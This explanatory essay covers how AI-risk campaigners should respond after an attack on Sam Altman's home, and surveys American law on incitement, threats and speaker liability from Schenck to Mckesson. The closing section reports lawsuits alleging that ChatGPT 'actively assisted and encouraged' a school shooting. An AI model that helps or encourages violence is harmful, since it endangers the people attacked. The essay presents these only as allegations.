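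Another proposed duty is to warn of harm without targeting named individuals. Mowshowitz accepts "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as a claim about cause and effect. But he wants campaigners to stop calling people murderers or evil, even if they think the words are accurate, and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves. He also condemned a San Francisco news site for publishing Altman's address in a report on a suspected second attack, which OpenAI said had nothing to do with Altman.

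The permitted claim, that a man is building a machine that will kill everyone, does not imply the forbidden one, that he is a murderer, though one can object that a listener could easily infer it. "Murderer" implies that he knows he will kill people, or at least does not care. Most AI executives presumably think they can avoid the disaster, just as Tiller did not think he was killing children. The word also conveys what such a person deserves. This restriction burdens campaigners who sincerely believe that the executives know they will kill people or do not care, because they must express their anger by describing what the companies do.

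Campaigners have readily accepted a duty to condemn violence plainly. PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute, which funds PauseAI, all condemned the attack on Altman's home. But the argument that their beliefs imply violence exposes them to criticism either way. Some opponents call them insincere if they condemn an attack, and others call them dangerous if they hesitate. Mowshowitz also complains that opponents keep raising the standard, faulting people for not condemning the attack loudly enough or in the right words. A reasonable standard would be a clear statement against violence, with reasons, that followers can find before anyone is hurt.

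Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, accepts a more active responsibility. He told *The Washington Post* (in a report reprinted by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*) that it was inappropriate to blame the AI safety community, but that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action. He said preventing radicalisation therefore has to be "an active, ongoing effort". Weiss-Blatt asks for something similar, but would also hold the campaigners responsible for what has already happened.

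Reporting threats is part of that effort. When Kirchner disappeared, one prominent campaigner phoned AI companies' security teams to warn them. Explicit threats like Kirchner's are easy to recognise, but campaigners write ambiguous things like "It's time to actually act" every day. Suppose one member of a 10,000-member forum is planning an attack, and its moderators would correctly suspect him but also wrongly suspect one in every hundred of the others. If they reported everyone they suspected, they would report about 100 innocent people along with him. Moderators may do better to speak privately to people who post ambiguous messages than to report or ban them all, since banned members can no longer hear others on the forum argue against violence.

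Some critics think this is not enough. A commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes wrote that people promoting the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to such attacks and that "it has to stop". That demand makes sense only if the warning is false or worthless. If the warning is true, or even has a fair chance of being true, silence would endanger far more people than speech does. The same demand would also require the nurse to keep quiet about the care home. The critics would have to show that the danger is not real, and the risk of violence is not evidence of that.

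The defenders want the companies to accept a duty to leave room for peaceful opposition. Platformer's columnist argues that people who believe they can rein in AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence, and he criticises OpenAI for lobbying against such laws. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, recommends engaging with these groups, though he does not blame them for the attack. The companies can answer that lobbying is itself a peaceful part of democracy, and that a duty to give way because someone might throw a firebomb would let violent people veto policy. That is a good reason not to let the attack determine the law, but it does not excuse the companies from answering the campaigners'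 arguments.

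## When does American law treat words as incitement?

To convict people who warn about AI of incitement, an American prosecutor who agreed with Sriram Krishnan about the attack on Sam Altman's home would have to prove that they meant to cause immediate lawbreaking. Showing that their warnings had moved the attacker would not be enough. Judges took about fifty years to reach that rule, and before then they let governments imprison people for much milder words.

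### Leaflets and manifestos

After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, Congress made it a crime to obstruct military recruitment. Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official in Philadelphia, mailed leaflets to men who had been drafted. The leaflets compared conscription to slavery but recommended only peaceful measures, such as a petition to repeal the draft. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the question was whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of a harm that Congress had the right to prevent. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had refused to serve. Holmes inferred that Schenck intended to obstruct the draft because he saw no other reason to send such a leaflet to conscripts.

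Holmes's phrase protected very few speakers at first. Later in 1919, in *Abrams v. United States*, the Court upheld sentences of up to twenty years for Russian immigrants who had thrown leaflets from a Manhattan window. The leaflets called for a general strike against American military intervention in Russia. This time Holmes dissented, and Justice Louis Brandeis joined him. Holmes wrote that nobody could suppose that "a silly leaflet by an unknown man" presented any immediate danger.

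Learned Hand, who later wrote the formula about the barge, took a different approach in *Masses Publishing Co. v. Patten* (1917). The New York postmaster had refused to carry *The Masses*, a radical magazine whose cartoons and articles praised men who resisted the draft. Hand, then a trial judge, ruled for the magazine. He thought judges should look at what the words urged instead of guessing at their effects, since almost any criticism of a war might lead somebody to disobey. Under his test, a writer could praise resisters but not tell readers they ought to resist. An appeals court reversed Hand within months. His test gave frightened wartime juries less room to guess, but a careful speaker could evade it by hinting.

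In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925) the Court upheld the conviction of Benjamin Gitlow, who had distributed a manifesto calling for strikes to bring about socialism. The majority held that the state need not measure the danger of each pamphlet, because "a single revolutionary spark may kindle a fire". Holmes dissented again. He answered the charge that the manifesto was an incitement and not just a theory by writing, "Every idea is an incitement." People act on an idea they believe, he wrote, unless another belief outweighs it or their energy fails. The only difference he saw between an opinion and an incitement in the narrower sense was "the speaker's enthusiasm for the result". If he was right, judges cannot recognise incitement from the idea alone and have to look at the speaker's aim and the circumstances.

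Brandeis explained which circumstances mattered in *Whitney v. California* (1927). The Court upheld Charlotte Anita Whitney's conviction for helping to found a communist party in California, although she had wanted it to seek power through elections. Brandeis concurred only because she had not raised the right argument at her trial, and the rest of his opinion reads like a dissent. He argued that the state may suppress speech only if a serious harm is so close that it may happen before people can discuss the matter fully. If there is time to answer a bad argument, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". John Stuart Mill had used much the same reasoning to distinguish a newspaper article from a speech to a mob.

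### Communists and the barge formula

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951) the Court moved away from Brandeis's approach. It upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government, although no uprising was near. Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted a formula that Hand, by then an appeals judge, had written for the same case. Judges were to ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction. This is nearly the barge formula, with the loss of speech as the burden. It allows the government to punish advocacy that is very unlikely to succeed if the feared harm is large enough. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a revolution that kills a million people amounts to a thousand expected deaths, which could justify closing a reading group.

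Six years later, in *Yates v. United States* (1957), the Court reversed the convictions of fourteen less prominent communists. Justice John Marshall Harlan read the statute as covering speakers who urged people to do something, now or in the future, but not those who merely urged them to believe something. This revived part of Hand's 1917 approach. But Harlan still allowed the government to punish a speaker who prepared a group for violence at some later date.

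### Clarence Brandenburg's "revengeance"

In the summer of 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, who led a Ku Klux Klan group in Ohio, invited a television reporter to film a rally on a farm. The film showed twelve hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross. Only the participants and the news crew were there. Brandenburg said that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court went on suppressing the white race, "it's possible that there might have to be some revengeance taken". An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison for advocating crime as a means of political reform.

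The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) took Brandenburg's appeal to the Supreme Court. *In Defense of Brandenburg* (Sykes, 2019) describes how Eleanor Holmes Norton, a young black lawyer who later served in Congress, worked on the brief. She took racist clients because she believed that civil rights activists were the main users of free speech and would benefit from the precedents. Another of Brandenburg's lawyers told the justices that the speech was "hyperbole self-evidently stupid and silly". Ohio replied that the speech was dangerous because television had carried it to a wide audience.

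The Court ruled for Brandenburg in a short unsigned opinion and overruled *Whitney*. It said that earlier cases, including *Dennis*, had already established its new rule, now called the Brandenburg test, although *Dennis* had given speech less protection. Gerald Gunther, a legal scholar who wrote Hand's biography, saw the test as combining Hand's attention to what a speaker urges with Holmes's and Brandeis's attention to immediate danger.

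In *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Ohio's law because neither the statute nor the trial judge's instructions to the jury distinguished advocacy from incitement. The Court did not analyse Brandenburg's words. *In defense of fiery words*, an essay from the American free-speech organisation FIRE, explains that his words were too vague and the possibility of violence too remote. That is a fair application of the test, but it is not in the opinion. Because the opinion doesn't show how the test applies to particular speech, later judges have had a good deal of room to disagree.

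### Intent, imminence and likelihood

Lawyers usually divide the test into three requirements, and prosecutors have to meet all of them.

The speaker must intend the lawbreaking. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, the Supreme Court said that its incitement decisions require specific intent, "presumably equivalent to purpose or knowledge". The comedian who repeats his routine about traffic wardens in front of a violent audience is only reckless, so he is not guilty of incitement. The nurse who accuses the care home staff is not guilty either, even if she is careless about her evidence. A speaker who is practically certain that a riot will follow but does not want one is harder to classify, because the Court mentioned "knowledge" only in passing.

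The lawbreaking must be imminent. This requirement, which comes from Brandeis, protects anyone who calls for violence at some indefinite time. The textbook chapter *Seditious Libel and Incitement to Illegal Action* suggests that a call to act "immediately" or "tomorrow" would probably be soon enough and a call to act next year would not, but notes that courts have no precise definition. According to FIRE, Attorney General Pam Bondi suggested after Charlie Kirk's assassination that the government might prosecute people for incitement if they celebrated the killing. Such prosecutions would almost certainly fail, because someone who merely celebrates a past killing is not urging anyone to act now.

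The lawbreaking must also be likely. A stranger who shouts at passing students to storm the library has the necessary intent and wants it done at once, but nobody will obey him. The leader of an angry group might succeed with the same words.

Some courts add that the words themselves must encourage lawbreaking, explicitly or implicitly. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said so in *Bible Believers v. Wayne County* (2015). Christian evangelists had carried a pig's head through an Arab festival in Michigan and insulted Islam, and some of the crowd threw bottles at them. The judges held that the police had violated the evangelists' rights by making them leave. Under this approach, a speaker who enrages his opponents without encouraging them to attack anyone, as Terry Jones did by burning a Quran, has not incited them.

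### Gregory Hess and Charles Evers

The Supreme Court first applied the test in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). Police were clearing a street after an anti-war demonstration when Gregory Hess said loudly, "We'll take the fucking street later," or possibly "again". Indiana convicted him of disorderly conduct. The justices reversed it because he was not addressing any particular person or group and, according to witnesses, did not seem to be urging the crowd back into the street. At worst, they wrote, he was advocating illegal action "at some indefinite future time".

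*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) was a harder case. In 1966 black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand equal treatment. Charles Evers, an official of the civil rights organisation NAACP, told several hundred people that if any of them went into "racist stores", "we're gonna break your damn neck". In another speech he warned that the sheriff could not be with boycott breakers at night to protect them. Some residents who ignored the boycott suffered violence, including shots fired at a house. The merchants sued, and a Mississippi court held Evers, the NAACP and many others liable for more than a million dollars in lost business.

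The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. The violence in 1966 had happened weeks or months after Evers's speech that year, and the Mississippi court had found no violence after his speech in 1969. The justices wrote that a speaker must be free to stir his audience with emotional appeals and cannot always stick to "dulcet phrases". They also found no other evidence that Evers had authorised violence, which might have changed the meaning of his speeches.

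Evers's words sound much more violent than Brandenburg's, and his audience included the people he was warning, so one could reasonably call them a threat instead of incitement. But the result bears out Norton's prediction, because a rule that the Court made in a Klansman's case saved the NAACP from a ruinous judgment thirteen years later.

### What makes no difference under the test

Incitement does not depend on whether the speaker's claims are true. A man who accurately tells a mob that the owner of a house killed a child, and urges them to hang him, can be guilty of incitement. A broadcaster who invents the same story and spreads it to millions is not guilty of incitement unless he intends an immediate attack, although the owner could sue him for defamation. Angove's proposal to define stochastic terrorism by its false or misleading claims would therefore have no direct counterpart in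 American incitement law.

The size of the audience is not part of the test. In *Yates* the Court had mentioned whether a group was of "sufficient size and cohesiveness" to make action likely, but *Brandenburg* contains no such condition. The same words might be incitement when spoken to ten men outside a house but not when broadcast to ten million television viewers, because scattered viewers have less chance to act together and more time to cool down.

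It also does not matter whether anybody commits a crime afterwards. If rain sends the crowd home, a speaker who meant it to riot is still guilty, provided a riot was likely when he spoke. If a listener kills somebody a month later, the killing does not turn lawful advocacy into incitement. In practice, judges may find it difficult to ignore what happened. According to the textbook, some critics accuse courts of judging likelihood by whether the crime took place. The justices wrote that violence following Evers's speech would have raised "a substantial question" about his liability. A riot is some evidence, but not proof, that one was likely.

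The justices also did not distinguish between kinds of lawbreaking, as the political scientist John Vile points out in *Incitement to Imminent Lawless Action*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment Encyclopedia. The same test therefore covers urging people to walk on the grass and urging them to plant a bomb, though Vile expects courts to treat the two differently. The omission at least stops a government from arguing, as it could under *Dennis*, that a severe enough harm justifies punishing speech even when the harm is remote.

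### "Fight like hell"

On 6 January 2021, as Congress met to confirm Joe Biden's election as president, Donald Trump spoke for 75 minutes to a crowd near the White House and told them that his opponents had stolen the election. Near the end he said that they would no longer have a country if they did not "fight like hell", and then told them to walk to the Capitol. Hundreds of people forced their way into the building, and many assaulted police officers. The Senate later acquitted Trump of inciting an insurrection. Federal prosecutors charged him in 2023 over his attempt to stay in power, but not with incitement.

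Eleven members of Congress and two police officers sued Donald Trump under the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871, which allows people to recover damages from those who conspire to stop federal officials from doing their jobs. Trump argued that the First Amendment protected his speech. In February 2022, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to dismiss the claims in *Thompson v. Trump*. At that stage Mehta had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and he held only that the speech was "plausibly" incitement.

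Mehta accepted that Trump had not explicitly called for violence, but he read *Hess* as allowing an implicit call to be enough, because the justices there had considered what a court could rationally infer from "the import of the language". Two earlier rallies in Washington had turned violent, supporters had posted about hanging people on 6 January, and a former aide had publicly predicted violence. Mehta inferred that Trump would have known that some of the crowd were prepared for it. He also considered that the organisers' permit did not allow a march, and that Trump and his campaign had come up with the idea of sending the crowd to the Capitol. He compared the speech to Mill's orator addressing the mob, with the Capitol as the corn dealer's house.

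Trump's lawyers pointed out that he told the crowd to make their voices heard "peacefully and patriotically". Mehta counted this in Trump's favour, but did not think a passing remark could outweigh what he said nearly an hour later. At the same rally, Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani called for "trial by combat". Mehta dismissed the claims against Giuliani because he had not said where or when the combat would happen.

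Jonathan Turley, a law professor, argued in *A Game of What-Aboutism* (2022) that the speeches at the rally were reckless but constitutionally protected. He thought Mehta's reasons for clearing the other speakers supported Trump too. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, since only Trump told the crowd to go to the building where his opponents were at work. But the textbook also concludes that Trump's words alone would probably be protected, so the case depends on how much a judge may consider besides the words themselves.

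### The rally in Louisville

Trump had won an earlier incitement case. In March 2016 protesters interrupted his campaign rally in Louisville, Kentucky, and he said, "Get 'em out of here," later adding, "Don't hurt 'em." Members of the crowd pushed and hit three of the protesters, who sued him. In *Nwanguma v. Trump* (2018) the Sixth Circuit ordered the trial judge to dismiss their claim. The court held that Trump had not advocated violence, that "don't hurt 'em" counted strongly against reading his words that way, and that courts must look at the speaker's words, not at how listeners may hear them.

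In some respects the Louisville protesters had the stronger case. Trump gave a direct instruction about people in the same room, and the crowd acted on it at once, so imminence was hardly in dispute. But the instruction had an obvious lawful meaning, because rally organisers may have hecklers removed. He also asked the crowd not to hurt anybody as he gave the instruction, whereas in 2021 he mentioned peace long before his final appeal.

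These differences do not fully reconcile the decisions. Mehta agreed that a listener's reaction cannot turn a speech into incitement, but he gave what the speaker knew about his audience far more weight than the Sixth Circuit did. He was free to do so because Sixth Circuit rulings do not bind courts in Washington.

### Colorado and the later rulings

In 2023 a group of Colorado voters asked a state court to remove Trump from the presidential primary ballot under a clause of the Fourteenth Amendment that bars from office certain people who have engaged in insurrection. Unlike Mehta in 2022, the Colorado judge, Sarah Wallace, held a trial. A sociologist who studies extremists testified that Trump and his far-right supporters had developed a shared language in which his calls to fight meant real violence. Wallace found that Trump had intended to incite violence and that the First Amendment did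 not protect the speech. She kept him on the ballot, however, because she thought the clause did not apply to presidents.

The Colorado Supreme Court upheld her findings on incitement in December 2023 and ruled four to three that the clause did apply. The three dissenters objected on other grounds. In March 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling because states may not enforce the clause against candidates for federal office. The justices did not discuss incitement. Wallace's finding is the only one a court has made after hearing witnesses, but it no longer has any legal effect.

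Meanwhile, the D.C. Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, had let the civil suits continue. It ruled only on whether Trump was immune as president and, as The Washington Times (2023) reported, declined to consider incitement. Trump then asked Mehta to reconsider in light of *Counterman*. His lawyers argued that a speaker's intent can excuse words that sound like incitement but cannot turn lawful words into incitement.

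Mehta rejected this in March 2026 in *Lee v. Trump* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He agreed that Trump would not be liable if he had merely ignored a known risk of violence, but thought that new testimony strengthened the case for intent. Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide, had told a congressional committee that before the speech Trump wanted security staff to remove the metal detectors. She recalled him saying that he did not care if people had weapons, because "they're not here to hurt me", and that they could march to the Capitol.

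Trump disputes Hutchinson's account. Even if it is accurate, it is better evidence of what he knew than of what he wanted. A man indifferent to the danger could have said the same thing, and indifference is recklessness. A jury could therefore believe her entirely and still find that Trump had not incited anyone.

The jury also might not hear about one of the more revealing pieces of evidence, a tweet Trump sent at 2:24 p.m., when rioters were already inside the Capitol. It said that Vice President Mike Pence had lacked "the courage to do what should have been done". Mehta ruled that the tweet was an official act, so the plaintiffs cannot use it against Trump. He confirmed the ruling in July 2026 but accepted that the tweet "arguably poured gasoline on the fire", according to Raw Story's *Trump immunity in question after judge finds tweet 'poured gasoline'* (2026). He allowed the plaintiffs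 to appeal.

Mehta had also made it possible for the appeals court to consider the incitement question before any trial. But in June 2026 he paused most of the suits while Trump appealed on immunity, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Wins Delay to Jan. 6 Civil Suits During Bid for Immunity* (2026) reported. The Justice Department has told the appeals court that the speech itself was an official act, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Trump's Jan. 6 Speech Was An Official Act*. If the judges accept that argument, they may never have to decide whether the speech was incitement.

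### When is a post imminent?

The justices who decided *Brandenburg* were thinking of speakers and crowds. Sykes, an ACLU lawyer, asks what imminence means for a tweet, and the Supreme Court has not answered. Suppose a man posts on Tuesday, "Burn down the clerk's house tonight." A woman reads it on Friday and burns the house down. He intended a crime within hours, so if anybody was likely to obey that night, he seems to meet the *Brandenburg* test whether or not the Friday fire counts as imminent.

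Suppose he writes, "Burn it down whenever you get the chance," and leaves the post online for a year. Like the speaker in *Hess*, he has named no time, so the post seems to be protected. Yet each new reader could act within minutes, before anyone has answered the argument. Brandeis's reasoning could support measuring imminence from when a person reads the post, but then almost any call for violence that stayed online would be imminent for somebody, and the requirement would protect very little. Prosecutors may have other options, since asking a particular person to commit a crime is a separate offence.

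The plaintiffs in the 6 January cases avoided the problem by not arguing that Trump's tweet of 19 December 2020, sent 18 days before the riot, was itself incitement. The tweet invited people to a protest that "will be wild", and some supporters took it as an order. The plaintiffs used it as background to his 6 January speech.

### Reading intent from context

Nobody can observe a speaker's intention, so courts have to infer it, as Holmes did with Schenck's leaflets. Courts disagree about whether the circumstances can also change what the words mean. Trump's lawyers want judges to consider the words alone first and stop there if they are lawful on their face. Mehta found no support for that sequence in the Supreme Court's decisions. *Counterman* favours his view, since the justices wrote there that incitement depends on "particular words used in particular contexts".

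The textbook calls the difficulty with a words-only approach the "Mark Antony problem". In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Antony turns the crowd against Brutus while repeatedly calling him an honourable man. In Rwanda in 1994, broadcasters told killers to "go to work". A court that considered only the dictionary meaning of those words would find nothing to punish.

But considering context can also make ordinary political language legally risky. Politicians of all parties tell supporters to fight. If a judge may consider what some supporters have posted online, a candidate with violent followers can say less than a candidate with peaceful ones. Trump's lawyers illustrated this with an imaginary rapper who knows that his lyrics sometimes lead to violence and shouts "Fight like hell!" at a concert, after which fans attack the guards. Mehta answered that the rapper would be comparable only if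 he had spent weeks telling his fans that particular people had robbed them, knew that some had come armed, and sent them to the place where those people were. Few speakers would meet all of these conditions, but another judge could require fewer.

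## When are American speakers liable without incitement?

Speakers who have not incited anyone under the Brandenburg test may still be liable for a death. A man who offers his neighbour $5,000 to kill a business partner next spring is not asking for an imminent crime, and a magazine that prints a killer's advertisement may not want any crime to happen. In such cases American judges apply the ordinary law on solicitation, aiding crimes, threats and negligence, which the First Amendment limits to varying degrees.

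### Asking for a crime

Someone who asks another person to commit a crime is guilty of solicitation as soon as he asks. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court explained why this does not conflict with freedom of speech. Hansen had made nearly $2 million by falsely telling hundreds of noncitizens that they could become citizens if an American adopted them. A jury convicted him under a law against encouraging or inducing people to enter or stay in the country illegally. An appeals court struck the law down because, read literally, it would also cover telling an immigrant friend that she ought to stay.

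The justices restored the law by seven votes to two, reading it to cover only people who intend to bring about a particular illegal act. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that such speech "has no social value". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that people who read the statute would not know it had this narrow meaning and might keep quiet.

A speaker can be guilty of solicitation without explicitly asking for a crime. In 2008 William White, a white supremacist, posted on his website the name, address and telephone numbers of a juror who had helped to convict another extremist. He did not ask anyone to hurt the juror, but he had often called for the killing of people he disliked, and his readers admired violence. A jury convicted him of soliciting a crime against the juror, and in 2012 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict. The tenants' organiser who reads out a landlord's address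 might therefore be guilty of solicitation if he hopes somebody will beat the landlord up, but not if he only wants people to write letters.

### A manual for murderers

In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Horn's former husband, who wanted the boy's compensation for a medical injury, had hired Perry. Perry had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and followed many of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin Press, for helping him.

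Paladin wanted a ruling on free speech alone, so it conceded for the sake of argument that it had meant to help criminals and had known that some would use the book to plan murders. The concession hurt its case in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), where a federal appeals court held that the Brandenburg test protects people who argue for lawbreaking but not people who intentionally teach a murderer how to kill. Scanlon had drawn a similar line in 1972, when he accepted that the state could restrict a recipe for nerve gas. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

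Since the publisher had conceded its intention, the decision does not show whether an author is liable for knowing that a few readers will misuse a book but not wanting them to. Writers of crime novels, chemistry textbooks and newspaper reports about burglary are in that position. Whether the Constitution protects such information is a difficult and unresolved question, according to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. Liability for knowingly distributing the information is possible, according to the post, but liability for negligently distributing it is unlikely.

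### Threats and the "Nuremberg Files"

A speaker can also frighten someone with the prospect of other people's violence. In the 1990s an anti-abortion group, the American Coalition of Life Activists, published posters that accused named doctors of crimes against humanity. It also supplied names for a website called the "Nuremberg Files", which struck through the names of murdered doctors and greyed out those of wounded ones. The group never wrote that it would hurt anybody, but gunmen had already killed three doctors after other activists put them on similar posters.

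Four doctors and two clinics sued, and a jury awarded them more than $100 million. In 2002 a federal appeals court voted six to five to uphold the finding that the posters and the website's list were threats, but it ordered the trial judge to reconsider the punitive damages. The majority reasoned that the group knew how doctors would interpret the posters after the earlier killings. Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, arguing that a threat is a warning of violence that the speaker controls, and that the group did not control the killers.

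His distinction works well when a speaker merely predicts violence, but less well when the speaker exploits it. A doctor who finds herself on a list that crosses out the names of murdered colleagues has the same reason to buy a bulletproof vest whether or not the publisher knows the next gunman.

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a speaker can be punished for a threat only if he was at least reckless, meaning that he knew others might regard his words as a threat of violence and said them anyway. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of messages to a singer he had never met, some of which frightened her so much that she stopped performing. Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening, and the justices vacated the conviction. Recklessness is a lower standard than the intention they require for incitement. Threats are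 usually further from political argument, so punishing them is less likely to deter people from debate. The Nuremberg Files verdict would probably satisfy the new rule, because the clinic law the doctors sued under already required an intention to intimidate.

### A radio contest and a gun for hire

In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station, KHJ, offered small cash prizes to the first listeners to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers in separate cars chased him at up to 80 miles an hour and forced another driver, Ronald Weirum, off the road, killing him. A jury awarded his family $300,000, and in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) California's supreme court upheld the award against the station's owner. The station did not want anyone to speed, but it had set up a race to a moving target and could easily foresee that young listeners would drive dangerously. The court rejected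 the free speech defence in a few sentences, reasoning that the First Amendment does not excuse a physical injury merely because words brought it about.

Two cases about *Soldier of Fortune*, a magazine for mercenaries and their admirers, show that liability may depend on a few words in an advertisement. In one, a former marine advertised for "high risk assignments", and a Texas man who wanted his wife killed hired him. In the other, the advertisement began "GUN FOR HIRE", offered discretion and said the advertiser would consider all jobs. A businessman hired the advertiser to have his partner killed, and the gunmen also wounded the partner's teenage son.

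The judges in both cases weighed the burden of a precaution against the risk, as Hand had done with the barge. In 1989 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas and Louisiana, overturned a $9.4 million award to the Texas family. It held that publishers need not reject every ambiguous advertisement that might lead to harm, since many people do dangerous jobs lawfully. In 1992 another appeals court upheld an award of more than $4 million over the "gun for hire" advertisement. It ruled that a publisher need not investigate advertisers but must refuse an advertisement whose words alone make a serious danger to the public obvious.

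Victims have had much less success in court when the words were part of an article, a film or a game. In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987), the Fifth Circuit overturned an award to the family of a 14-year-old boy who died imitating a dangerous practice the magazine had described. The article repeatedly warned readers not to try it, and the judges held that it was not incitement. Judge Edith Jones objected that her colleagues did not need to suggest that the First Amendment would also defeat other kinds of claim. After a 14-year-old shot dead three fellow students in Kentucky in 1997, their parents sued companies whose films and games he had enjoyed. An appeals court ruled in 2002 that the companies could not have foreseen the shootings, because millions of people had played the same games without killing anyone.

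### The rock in Baton Rouge

Holding a radio station or a magazine liable for carelessness did not bar it from discussing politics. *Mckesson v. Doe* raises the question of whether carelessness is enough for liability when the defendant was leading a protest.

On 9 July 2016 people in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, protested after police officers shot dead Alton Sterling, a black resident. DeRay Mckesson, a well-known Black Lives Matter activist, came to join them. Some people looted a shop and threw water bottles at the police, and part of the crowd went onto the highway. An unidentified person then threw a rock or a piece of concrete that hit Officer John Ford in the face. Ford lost teeth, suffered a concussion and lasting damage to his sight, and left the police. He sued Mckesson for negligence, arguing that anyone who leads a crowd onto a busy road should expect a violent clash with the police.

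The case has been in the courts ever since. A trial judge dismissed it in 2017, and the Fifth Circuit revived it in 2019. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2020 because it was unclear whether Louisiana allowed such claims. In 2022 Louisiana's supreme court said it did, recognising a duty "not to negligently precipitate the crime of a third party". The Fifth Circuit again let the case proceed in 2023, eleven days before the *Counterman* decision. According to the ACLU's *Mckesson v. Doe*, the Supreme Court declined to intervene in April 2024, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor suggested that *Counterman* should govern any later proceedings. In July 2024 the trial judge examined the evidence and ruled for Mckesson.

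In March, two of the three Fifth Circuit judges in *Ford v. McKesson* (2026) reversed that ruling and ordered a jury trial. Edith Jones, who had objected in the *Hustler* case, wrote the opinion. She pointed to Ford's testimony that Mckesson had ordered people into the road, and to Mckesson's admission that he knew from other protests that blocking highways could lead to violence. She thought *Counterman* changed nothing, because a man who directs people to block a road intends disorder.

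Judge Carolyn King dissented, partly because of what Ford admitted under questioning. He first said he had not personally heard Mckesson give orders, but changed his answer after his own lawyer asked whether he was having memory problems. He also said the crowd had been throwing things "all day" before anyone led it into the road. King added that the ruling created a heckler's veto, because opponents could expose an organiser to ruinous damages merely by threatening violence.

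In July, the full Fifth Circuit voted ten to six not to rehear *Ford v. Mckesson* (2026). Judge James Ho defended the refusal on the principle that the First Amendment "protects protest, not trespass", whatever the protesters' cause. Judge Don Willett, writing for the six, replied that Ford was suing over an assault, not a roadblock. He argued that under *Claiborne Hardware* a leader is liable for somebody else's violence only if he authorised, directed, ratified or incited it. Every big rally and sports celebration carries some foreseeable risk of violence.

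Willett's argument is stronger. Mckesson may have to pay a fine for standing in the road, but the obstruction did not cause Ford's broken jaw. Ho could reply that people are ordinarily liable when they carelessly expose others to crime, as the landlord in Washington did. But even that rule requires a causal link, which is hard to find when the throwing had started earlier and nobody knows whether the thrower had even noticed Mckesson. On 20 November 2026 Mckesson's lawyers at the ACLU (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether organisers can be liable for violence that they did not intend.

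### Companies that pass words on

Most violent propaganda now reaches people through companies that did not write it. On 1 January 2017, an Islamic State (ISIS) gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law against knowingly giving substantial help to terrorists. The companies knew that ISIS used their services to recruit, and the family argued that the companies had done too little about it.

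In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It compared them to telephone companies, which do not become accomplices when criminals make calls. The Court reasoned that ISIS had used the same services as billions of other people, that the algorithms had matched its videos with interested viewers as they did all other content, and that nothing connected the companies to the nightclub attack. The decision interprets a terrorism law, not the First Amendment, but lawyers often cite it when someone sues a company for failing to stop its users.

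Online companies also have a defence that newspapers lack. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what other people post. Families of the ten people killed in Buffalo in 2022 tried to avoid this defence by suing over the services' design. They argued that companies including Meta and YouTube's owner had built addictive products that fed the gunman ever more racist material to keep him watching. A New York judge allowed the claims in 2024, but an appeals court dismissed them in July 2025 by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that the design could not have harmed anyone without the racist posts, which other users had written. The dissenters regarded the feeds as the companies' own conduct.

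### Suits over conversations with chatbots

Section 230 may not protect a company from liability for its chatbot's replies, because no other user writes them. Victims of violence have begun to test this in court.

The largest group of claims, described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Its staff discussed telling the police but decided against it, and she opened another account. Victims, their relatives and the province are suing OpenAI. The victims and relatives accuse it of negligence and of aiding the attack. On 7 December 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claims. It argued that it does not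 have the kind of duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person, and that ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times.

OpenAI has made a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. One plaintiff, Mall (2026), describes ChatGPT in *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* as a product that "actively assisted and encouraged" the attack. Another suit includes a claim of negligent entrustment, according to the National Law Review. This kind of claim can be brought against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. Florida itself has sued OpenAI and opened a criminal investigation.

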